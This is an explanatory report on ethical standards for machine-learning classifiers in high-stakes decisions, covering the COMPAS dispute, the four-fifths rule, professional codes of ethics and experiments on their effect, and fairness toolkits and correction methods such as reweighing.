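# Ethical standards for machine learning in high-stakes decisions, and the limits of voluntary codes

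## What is a high-stakes classifier, and what kinds of standards apply to it?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, banks use them to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not, and employers use them to narrow several thousand applications to a number that a recruiter can read. A system is high-stakes if its outputs materially affect a person's job, credit, health care, education, housing or liberty. Such a system usually has a developer, which builds it, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. These are often separate organisations, and a rule that binds one may not apply to the other.

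To build a classifier, a developer gathers records of past cases and their outcomes. A training procedure then searches for a formula that reproduces those outcomes from the other facts in the records. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the formula multiplies each fact about a person (years of experience, say, or a test mark) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A decision also requires a threshold. For example, an employer might interview applicants who score 0.6 or more and turn down the rest. Larger models replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated calculation, but the sequence of data, score, threshold and decision is usually the same.

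### Where people make the choices

People choose what the model predicts, which data it learns from, where the threshold lies and what the deployer does with the result. COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts, illustrates all these choices. Much of the public evidence about it comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which compared two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' later criminal records.

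Northpointe intended its recidivism score to predict a new offence within two years. Nobody has a full record of offences, only of arrests and charges, so Northpointe and ProPublica both counted arrests. Someone who reoffends but isn't caught is therefore counted as not having reoffended, and if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will look riskier by comparison than they are. Employers have the same difficulty. No database records whether someone is suited to a job, so developers instead use a manager's rating, how long past employees stayed, or whether they were hired at all. Charlotte Burrows (2026) is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US federal law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she writes that the question for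 any screening device under US civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story that accompanied the analysis, reported that COMPAS scores drew on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that education and employment were among the factors but kept the calculation secret. Old records can carry past prejudice into a model, and they may hold too few examples of some groups for the model to learn much about them. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, lists both among the common sources of bias.

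COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A court that treats "medium" as a warning is in effect using a threshold of 5, while one that treats only "high" as a warning is using 8. The lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not.

The deployer decides how a classifier is used. Broward County consulted the score mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. ProPublica found that among defendants labeled high-risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would therefore have overestimated the danger from women, without any change to the formula.

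### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to decide which applicants advance to an interview. Suppose also that we know who is suited to the job, though in practice we never quite do. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Suited applicants | 400 | 150 |
| Unsuited applicants | 600 | 350 |
| Suited applicants who advance | 320 | 105 |
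| Unsuited applicants who advance | 80 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 140 / 500 = 28% |
| True positive rate | 320 / 400 = 80% | 105 / 150 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 600 = 13.3% | 35 / 350 = 10% |
| Precision | 320 / 400 = 80% | 105 / 140 = 75% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Among all applicants, qualified or not, two in five from group A and a little over one in four from group B get an interview.

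The true positive rate is the chance that the classifier accepts a suited applicant. Suited applicants face a 20% risk of wrongful rejection in group A and a 30% risk in group B. This rate probably matters most to them.

The false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants who benefit from the tool's mistakes by getting an interview. It is slightly higher in group A than in group B.

Precision is the share of advancing applicants who are suited to the job. It mainly concerns the employer, which wants to know how many interviews it will waste. It also affects applicants indirectly. An interviewer who learns that one in four interviewees from group B is unsuited, compared with one in five from group A, may be more suspicious of the next candidate from group B.

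### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

American employment practice expresses the comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, here 28 / 40 = 0.70. The benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal agencies. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability. They predate machine learning in hiring by decades, but the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed their use for AI, and a summary on the legal site JD Supra confirms that the agency considered them applicable to algorithmic tools.

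In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies described 0.8 as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and gave examples of exceptions in both directions. An employer that picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but four selections are too few to support a conclusion. If a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide, the ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

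With 1,500 applicants, the employer in the hiring example cannot blame the gap on a small sample. The gap of 12 percentage points is about four and a half times its standard error, and chance alone would almost never produce one that large. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the employer would have to advance 160 people from group B instead of 140.

However, even a tool that advanced every suited applicant and nobody else would fall below the threshold, because the selection rates would be 40% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75. The impact ratio doesn't account for who is suited, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate but not enough to reach a conclusion. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example with data showing that its results predict job performance. Validation may be hard where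 "suited" is based on the opinions of past managers.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica made COMPAS a public controversy in 2016 with similar arithmetic. It treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending and checked the predictions for 7,214 defendants over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Unlike in hiring, a positive result here counts against the person, and a false positive can help keep them in jail.

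Northpointe defended the score as unbiased because it classified black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. The precision figures supported the company, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend. ProPublica replied that this was the perspective of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. Both sides had calculated correctly but used different measures, and when two groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all of them.

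ProPublica made a mistake in building its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected it and found a two-year recidivism rate of 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's data. The mistake also distorted the precision figures, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it does not undermine the central criticism of the score.

### Kinds of measure, from weakest to strongest

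Professional societies, companies, standards organisations and governments have all tried to influence the choices that produce these numbers. Their measures differ most in what happens to people who ignore them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Members of the society that issues it | The society, usually after a complaint | A reprimand or loss of membership |
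| Toolkit or checklist | Nobody, unless an employer requires it | The team itself or its managers | Whatever the employer decides, often nothing |
| Company pledge | The company that makes it | The company, plus any outsiders who take an interest | Bad publicity, occasionally a claim of deception |
| Technical standard | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract | The organisation or its customers | No valid claim to conform; perhaps a contract dispute |
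| Certification | The holder of the certificate | An outside certification body | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Legal requirement | Everyone within the law's scope | Regulators, courts and people who sue | Fines, damages or an order to change the practice |

Everything above the last row is voluntary, meaning that a person or company may decline it without legal penalty. The ranking is only approximate among the weakest standards. A professional body can expel a member who breaks its code, but this sanction is mild because software engineers in most places need no licence and an expelled member can keep building classifiers. A fairness toolkit, software that computes error and selection rates by group and offers methods to reduce the differences, has no sanction of its own. The case for ranking it as stronger than a code is that an employer can require its use before a product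 is released. Mim distinguishes such analysis tools from guidance tools such as Deon, which adds an ethics checklist to a software project. Only 20 of the 62 open-source fairness projects in the survey were actively maintained.

A pledge commits a whole company rather than one engineer, but the company writes the terms and can usually rewrite them. With a technical standard, the company no longer writes the terms. Many technical standards are management-system standards, which specify how an organisation must run its processes, not how well a given product must perform. A certificate based on one therefore doesn't show that a product performs well, and the certified employer in the hiring example could still have a ratio of 0.70.

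Measures can also gain force when regulators or lawmakers build on them. In an early example, the Uniform Guidelines, agencies designed the validation rules to match the testing standards of the American Psychological Association and two other professional bodies. In the European Union, a maker that follows a type of technical standard called a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement.

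Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 sets legally binding standards for hiring. It applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, so an employer that uses a hiring tool is responsible for its results even if another firm built it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps at trial for a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another. Applicants from group B would first have to show that the classifier, and not some other part of the process, caused the disparity. The employer would then have to show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeded, the applicants could still win by proving that it had refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, such as another hiring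 tool.

How much this threatens an employer depends on who is willing to enforce it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the federal executive, concluded in that June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Courts do not have to agree, but the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines' interpretive provisions. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the withdrawal to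 take effect.

Withdrawal would change less than it seems to. The EEOC (2026) notes that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never had the force of a statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review points out, and employers would lose the accepted method of proving that a tool is valid. Some jurisdictions, including New York City, go further than federal law and require a bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which someone other than the developer or deployer tests outcomes across groups. An employer that recruits in several states may end up using the strictest state's rules as its minimum standard.

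## What do professional codes ask of engineers, and do they change decisions?

Professional societies have published codes of ethics for more than a century. The best known in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. ACM (2018) adopted the current version in June 2018. It replaced a version from 1992, when many members "saw computing work as purely technical," according to ACM president Cherri Pancake. The code has 25 principles, each with a few paragraphs of guidance. Members have to weigh the principles against each other and put the public good first. The drafters warn that the code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems.

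### What the codes require

The ACM code names machine learning in only one principle, 2.5, on evaluating computer systems. ACM asks for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them often as the system changes in use, "or it should not be deployed." They must also report anything that might lead to a major risk. A single test before launch would not be enough for a hiring classifier. The mix of applicants changes and the employer may retrain the model on its own recent decisions, so a tool that meets the four-fifths rule in January may fail it in December. ACM doesn't specify how often makers must reassess risks or who decides whether a risk is predictable.

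Principle 1.4, on fairness, prohibits prejudicial discrimination on grounds such as age, disability, race and sex, and requires even careful decision processes to give people some way to seek redress. Members should also avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people." It is hard to tell whether the classifier in the hiring example, with its impact ratio of 0.70, breaks this principle. Nobody set out to exclude group B, so the word "prejudicial" may not fit, and ACM gives no ratio or error rate to settle the question. ACM also does not choose among the competing measures of fairness. If the code had been in force in 2016, both Northpointe and ProPublica could have cited principle 1.4, Northpointe to defend equal precision and ProPublica to object to unequal false positive rates.

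Principle 3.7 applies to systems that have become part of the infrastructure of society, and mainly to the leaders of the organisations that develop them. These leaders should set fair policies on access, including for people who may have been left out before, and monitor how far society comes to depend on the system. Where no suitable standards of care exist, computing professionals have a duty to see that someone develops them. The principle fits a hiring tool that many employers share, though it does not mention machine learning. A fault in such a tool can shut an applicant out of much of an industry, rather than out of one interview.

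IEEE, a large professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, has a shorter code. Its members promise to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it, and to improve public understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems." They also promise not to discriminate on grounds such as race, disability or age, but that promise appears alongside those on harassment and bullying and covers how members themselves treat other people. The code does not specifically address discrimination by systems that members build.

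The most detailed code, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (1999) from ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, has 80 clauses under eight principles. None mentions machine learning, but several apply to it directly. Engineers should maintain the integrity of data and watch for outdated or flawed records. They should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe, meets its specification and passes appropriate tests. Managers must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. An outsider could find out whether a manager had done either of these things, but it would be much harder to establish whether somebody had taken extraordinary care.

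### What happens to a member who breaks a code

ACM can discipline only its own members. Under the enforcement procedures in place in 2022, anyone who suspects a violation normally has 180 days to file a complaint, and the chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics may decline to pursue it. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM, to suspension and expulsion. A member who disputes the chair's recommendation can have a hearing before ACM's Council, where a sanction takes effect only if three-quarters of all Council members vote for it. People who object to the outcome can go to an appeals committee.

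The time limit suits complaints about misconduct at a conference better than complaints about harm from a classifier, which can take longer to detect. ProPublica could check the COMPAS scores only because it had two years of later criminal records, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a tool was involved. The chair can accept a late complaint but doesn't have to.

Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the 2018 ACM code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot." He said the society now preferred to talk to people and companies about their decisions and help them repair any harm.

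One expulsion did become public. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ACM's Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. Investigators had found that he gave a student the names and scores of the people reviewing the student's paper and had the student draft comments for reviewers to post as their own. ACM also banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036.

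That is a severe penalty for an academic in computer science. An engineer at a company that sells hiring software may never publish a paper, so the same ban would probably have little effect on them. Li's offence also involved abuse of ACM's own peer review system rather than harm to people from a product. ACM keeps most cases confidential, so it may have sanctioned members over harmful products without announcing it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, some people want the society to disclose more about the violations it finds.

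State licensing would give a code more force, because a licensing board can take away an engineer's right to do certain kinds of work. American engineering bodies tried to extend licensing to software. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the National Society of Professional Engineers, two IEEE organisations and the Texas licensing board developed a software version of the professional engineering exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and 19 registered for the next one, in April 2018. NCEES decided to end the exam after April 2019.

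IEEE-USA, one of the bodies behind the exam, partly blamed the requirement that candidates first pass a test in the fundamentals of engineering, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. But a more suitable entry test might not have saved the exam. Few software jobs require a licence, so passing probably didn't qualify most candidates for any work they couldn't already do.

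### Are principles useless?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine to argue that principles alone will not make AI ethical. Doctors have a common aim, the health of the patient, whereas AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems score. Medicine also has a long history of working out in detail what good practice means, and proven methods for turning broad principles into decisions about particular patients. Doctors who fall short may have to answer to a licensing board or a court. Mittelstadt finds little of this in AI development.

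The evidence on enforcement and licensing supports him on accountability. His point about common aims may be more serious, because better enforcement would not remove the conflict. The ACM can declare the public good paramount, but the customer for a hiring tool is the employer, and the applicant has no say in the purchase.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn, a researcher at Western Sydney University, goes further and calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. He calls them meaningless because words such as "fairness" and "privacy" have no agreed content, so a company can define them to suit a product it has already designed. He calls them isolated because engineers learn and work in places that largely ignore ethics. He cites interviews at five companies where everyone agreed that ethics was important, but nobody could say that their own development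 work took it into account. He calls them toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks its principles. The outside advisory council on AI that Google announced in 2019, for example, had no power to veto a project. Munn also believes that principles do harm, because they absorb money and effort that could go into work such as auditing, and because companies can use them to delay legislation.

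The criticism that such principles are meaningless is only partly fair. Measures of fairness can conflict, as they did over COMPAS, and which one matters most depends on what the classifier is for, so a principle that covers every use has to be general. A guideline can still include specific requirements, for instance that developers choose a measure, explain the choice to the people affected and test the system against it, but the ACM code does not go that far.

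A principle without penalties can still be useful, since regulators may later build on it, as the American agencies did with psychologists' testing standards. But this can take years, and Munn's complaint is hard to answer on this point, because a company can meanwhile advertise its principles and carry on as before.

A code can also help an engineer who wants to refuse. The software engineering code was meant to define what a manager may not properly request, and to give individuals and teams something to appeal to. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to leave the results for group B out of a report to a customer. The engineer can reply that the profession's code forbids it, which is easier than setting a personal opinion against the manager's. Principle 2.6 of the ACM code makes a professional's own ethical judgment the final guide in deciding whether to take on an assignment. Neither code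 can save the engineer's job, since neither society has any power over an employer that is not a member. A code also helps only if the engineers who know it use it.

### An experiment with the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the ACM code affects what developers say they would do. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and the professionals all had at least five years' experience. The design followed an older experiment in which reading a company's code of ethics had no significant effect on business students.

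Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of two descriptions of it. The control group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group read that the backbone was the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from the older experiment. None of these subjects is specific to machine learning.

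The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. Two students assigned to the code neither opened the full version nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page that described the company, but leaving them out did not change the result.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or Dieselgate. Volkswagen had programmed certain diesel cars to keep their emissions within legal limits only when they detected an inspection. Some of its engineers complained to management but did not go to the authorities. An article in Communications of the ACM cites a critic who argued, based on the software engineering code, that they should have. Participants who faced a similar request answered as follows.

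| Participants | Would build the cheating software | Unsure | Would not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students in the control group | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals in the control group | 21 of 56 (38%) | 3 | 32 |

The paper gives the counts for options A and B without describing the options, but A must mean building the software. Nineteen students recalled the real scandal, and none of them would have built it. If B meant building it, all 19 must have chosen A or been unsure, but only 16 students did either. So two in five professionals were willing to write software that cheats an official test, and those who had seen the code of ethics were no less willing than the rest.

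Remembering the scandal seemed to affect the students' decisions more than the code did. Of the 44 students who did not mention Dieselgate, 12 (27%) would have built the software, compared with none of the 19 who did, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if someone helps them see the parallel with a notorious case. That is plausible, but the researchers did not control which students knew about Dieselgate, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The researchers also asked about news stories after the vignettes, when a student who had just agreed to build the software had a reason not to mention the scandal. Only one professional mentioned it, which is too few for a comparison.

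With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more on a single vignette. The researchers' correction for testing 11 vignettes at once raised that threshold further. A code that persuaded one developer in ten to refuse would be worthwhile, but this experiment would probably have missed the effect. On the Dieselgate vignette, the professionals' answers are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 24-point rise in the share willing to build the software.

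The largest gap among professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property. Of the 49 who had seen the code, 35 (71%) chose option A, compared with 28 (50%) of the 56 who had not. A 21-point gap would arise by chance in roughly one comparison in 40, so finding one among 11 vignettes would not be very surprising.

The control group had also just read that the company prized ethics, so the experiment did not compare a code with no ethical prompt at all. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought ethical behaviour definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. At most, the results suggest that the text of the code adds little to a general appeal to ethics. The participants were answering a questionnaire, without pressure from a deadline or a manager. The researchers never observed anyone at work, although Munn cites the experiment as evidence that developers kept to their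 established ways of working.

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still called keeping ACM's code up to date "an admirable thing" in NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

Research in other fields is mixed. Several experiments reviewed by McNamara and colleagues found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. A survey of 613 American management accountants, *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, distinguished employers' codes from those of professional bodies. Accountants whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more likely to report what they saw. Professional codes had no influence on either. The survey cannot show that company codes reduced wrongdoing, because well-run companies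 may be more likely to adopt them. Still, accountancy is an older and better organised profession than software engineering, so one might have expected its professional codes to have more effect.

### A field experiment on biased data

Controlled experiments are rare in this field, and most measure opinions or intentions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, instead examined what engineers built. About 400 machine learning engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. They then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. Most of the engineers were students in a university machine learning course, who did the task as graded homework, and another 60 were freelancers with nearly four years' experience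 on average. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check each prediction against a real test result.

A control group of engineers received training data with a realistic fault in how the sample had been selected. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the study's preregistered plan, describes this as a "dataset of convenience" that was biased against women and matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A second group received representative data. The other groups received the faulty data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. Some of these engineers also received a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within every group, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy, which for students meant different pass marks and amounts of extra credit.

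Faulty data was the main cause of biased predictions. Two-thirds of the benefit of representative data came from the data itself and one-third from the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards, probably because an extra hour of work improved their results more.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance (how widely the errors scatter) rather than bias (a consistent error in one direction). Suppose an algorithm rates women 10 points too low on average and also makes large random errors in both directions. An engineer who takes more care may shrink the random errors without changing the 10-point average error.

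Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice and produced worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. This suggests that adding technical detail to vague principles may not fix them if nobody checks that engineers have understood it.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased algorithms if they were women, belonged to a minority, or scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias. But two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results than averaging those of two men. This suggests that a diverse team improves a classifier because its members make different mistakes, and that putting one person from an under-represented group in charge of fairness helps less.

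The reminder is the part of the experiment most like a professional code, since both are instructions to think about bias that supply no method. It led engineers to work more carefully but did little to make their work fairer. The experiment also gave engineers more reason to avoid bias than a company might. The researchers graded every algorithm on a representative sample, so an engineer whose algorithm underrated women lost marks. An employer that judges a hiring tool by how well it reproduces managers' past ratings may reward the same error.

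The results may also apply more to beginners than to experienced staff. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned to hire 200 professional developers but recruited only the 60 freelancers, and the average participant from the university course had little more than a year of work experience. But nearly a third of the course participants had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company.

### When an AI model writes the code

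Both experiments treated the engineer as the person who decides what the program does. Many programmers now spend less time writing code than directing AI models and reviewing their output. An AI model cannot join ACM or be expelled from it, so the codes can apply only to the people who work with the model.

The 1999 software engineering code covers this situation better than one might expect from its age. Its first clause makes engineers accept full responsibility for "their own work," and other clauses leave them little room to avoid responsibility by arguing that the model's work is not theirs. Whoever approves software must have good reason to believe it is safe, regardless of who or what wrote it. Engineers must also take responsibility for finding, correcting and reporting errors in the software they work on. They may endorse a document only if they agree with it and either supervised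 its preparation or are competent to judge it.

These duties can be hard to meet. A reviewer who receives more code than anyone could read cannot form a well-founded belief by reading it. For a hiring classifier, the reviewer would need tests of selection and error rates by group, and enough authority to delay a release when the results are bad. If the company's schedule allows neither, much of the responsibility belongs to its managers. The ACM/IEEE-CS code requires managers to have effective procedures for promoting quality and reducing risk, and forbids them to ask an engineer for anything that conflicts with it.

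Some of these tools may be built without an engineer. A personnel manager could ask an AI model for a tool that ranks applicants by how long similar employees stayed, and so choose the target, the data and the threshold without writing any code. ACM designed its code of ethics to guide "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way," which would include this manager. But the manager has probably never heard of it. Even among the 105 professional developers in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, only 39 had known it existed.

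## What can a fairness toolkit measure and correct?

A fairness toolkit gives engineers a way to measure discrimination, while a professional code can only require them to avoid it. Four of the best-known toolkits are Aequitas, Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, all free and open source.

### The four main toolkits

The basic input is a table with one row per person, so the hiring example needs 1,500 rows. Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing classifiers, requires a column for the true outcome, one for the classifier's output and at least one for a grouping such as sex. It calculates a set of rates for each group and charts the gaps between groups. It also includes methods for correcting those gaps.

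Fairlearn started at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. Its main function takes any performance measure a developer chooses and calculates it separately for each group (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*). Developers can also compare several models on a chart that plots overall performance against a fairness measure.

IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit has an especially large catalogue. It launched with more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*), and its repository now lists 15 correction methods. The developer has to specify which outcome is favourable and which group has historically had the advantage.

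Google's What-If Tool is a visual interface that requires little or no code. The user loads a trained model and some data, then edits one person's details to see how the score changes, or looks for the most similar person who got the opposite result. The tool can also set thresholds for each group to meet a chosen definition of fairness. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (*The What-If Tool*, 2019) had hoped that journalists and activists would use it, but it requires a trained model and a dataset, so in practice its users were limited to people with some experience of machine learning.

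Some fairness toolkits have been updated much more recently than others. As of June 2026, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, Fairlearn's latest release was from that month and Aequitas's was from February. The latest version of AI Fairness 360 was from April 2024, and that of the What-If Tool was from October 2021. An old toolkit can still calculate a selection rate, but it may not run alongside newer software. AI Fairness 360 supports versions 3.8 to 3.11 of the programming language Python, while Fairlearn requires 3.11 or later, so a developer using both in one project needs version 3.11.

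Many smaller projects fare worse. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 and found that 53% became inactive within three years. Projects with ties to industry or other non-academic organisations were the best maintained. Such ties do not guarantee maintenance, as shown by AI Fairness 360, which IBM moved to LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2020.

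### Four definitions of fairness

Most of the metrics compare the same few rates in different ways. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is suited to the job, Ŷ = 1 that the classifier advances them, and G their group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

In the hiring example the rates are 40% and 28%, so the classifier misses demographic parity by 12 percentage points.

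In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that an employer can satisfy demographic parity carelessly. The employer could leave group A alone and choose 200 of the 500 people in group B by lottery. Both selection rates would be 40%, but only about 60 of the 200 would be suited, compared with the 105 suited people the classifier selected. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In this example, a perfect classifier would also fail the four-fifths rule.

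Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead, which requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In this example, 80% of suitable applicants from group A get an interview, compared with 70% from group B. If group B's rate were also 80%, 15 more of its suitable applicants would get an interview.

Equalised odds is stricter, because it requires equal false positive rates as well:

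P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The classifier fails on both counts, since the false positive rates are 13.3% and 10%.

Predictive parity requires equal precision, so that an invitation to interview is equally good evidence of suitability in either group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Precision is 80% in group A and 75% in group B, so the classifier fails this test too, though by less.

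The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Wexler and colleagues define equal opportunity as similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model predicts as positive, which is effectively predictive parity. A developer who relied on that wording would report a 5-point gap in the hiring example, but the gap is 10 points under the original definition of equal opportunity.

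### Reweighing the data before training

Developers can try to reduce such gaps at three stages, starting before training. For that first stage, AI Fairness 360 includes reweighing, a method Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012. It gives some records more weight than others without changing the records themselves.

Suppose the employer's training data has the same make-up as its applicants. Of 1,500 people, 550 (36.7%) are suited. If suitability were unrelated to group, 36.7% of each group would be suited. Reweighing divides the number of people expected on that assumption by the actual number.

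| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suited | 400 | 367 | 0.92 |
| Group A, unsuited | 600 | 633 | 1.06 |
| Group B, suited | 150 | 183 | 1.22 |
| Group B, unsuited | 350 | 317 | 0.90 |

The training procedure then counts a mistake about a suited person from group B as 1.22 mistakes, and a mistake about an unsuited person from that group as 0.90. In a flexible model that uses group as an input, an applicant from group B who would have scored 0.55 now scores about 0.62, and an applicant from group A who would have scored 0.62 now scores about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.6, the applicant from group B now passes and the applicant from group A no longer does.

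If the model isn't given the group, the effect is smaller and depends on how well other facts, such as postcode, predict it, so the developer has to train the model and measure the gap again. If the original records were right, the new scores are also less accurate. They overstate group B's chances of being suited and understate group A's, so a score of 0.6 no longer means a 60% chance.

### Adding a constraint during training

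Reweighing sets the weights on training examples once, without targeting a particular gap between groups. The reductions method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, keeps adjusting the weights until the classifier meets a limit the developer sets on a chosen gap. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 both offer the reductions method.

The procedure begins with an ordinary classifier and measures the gap, here 12 points in selection rates. It then changes the penalties for individual decisions to discourage the gap. Suppose that every mistake normally carries a penalty of 1 and every correct decision a penalty of 0. The procedure might subtract 0.2 from the penalty for advancing anyone from group B and add 0.1 to the penalty for advancing anyone from group A. The adjustment for group A is half the size because group A has twice as many people.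 Rejecting a suited person from group B still carries a penalty of 1, but advancing that person now carries a penalty of −0.2, so the difference between the wrong and right decisions is 1.2. That difference is only 0.8 for unsuited people from group B. In group A, it is 0.9 for suited people and 1.1 for unsuited people.

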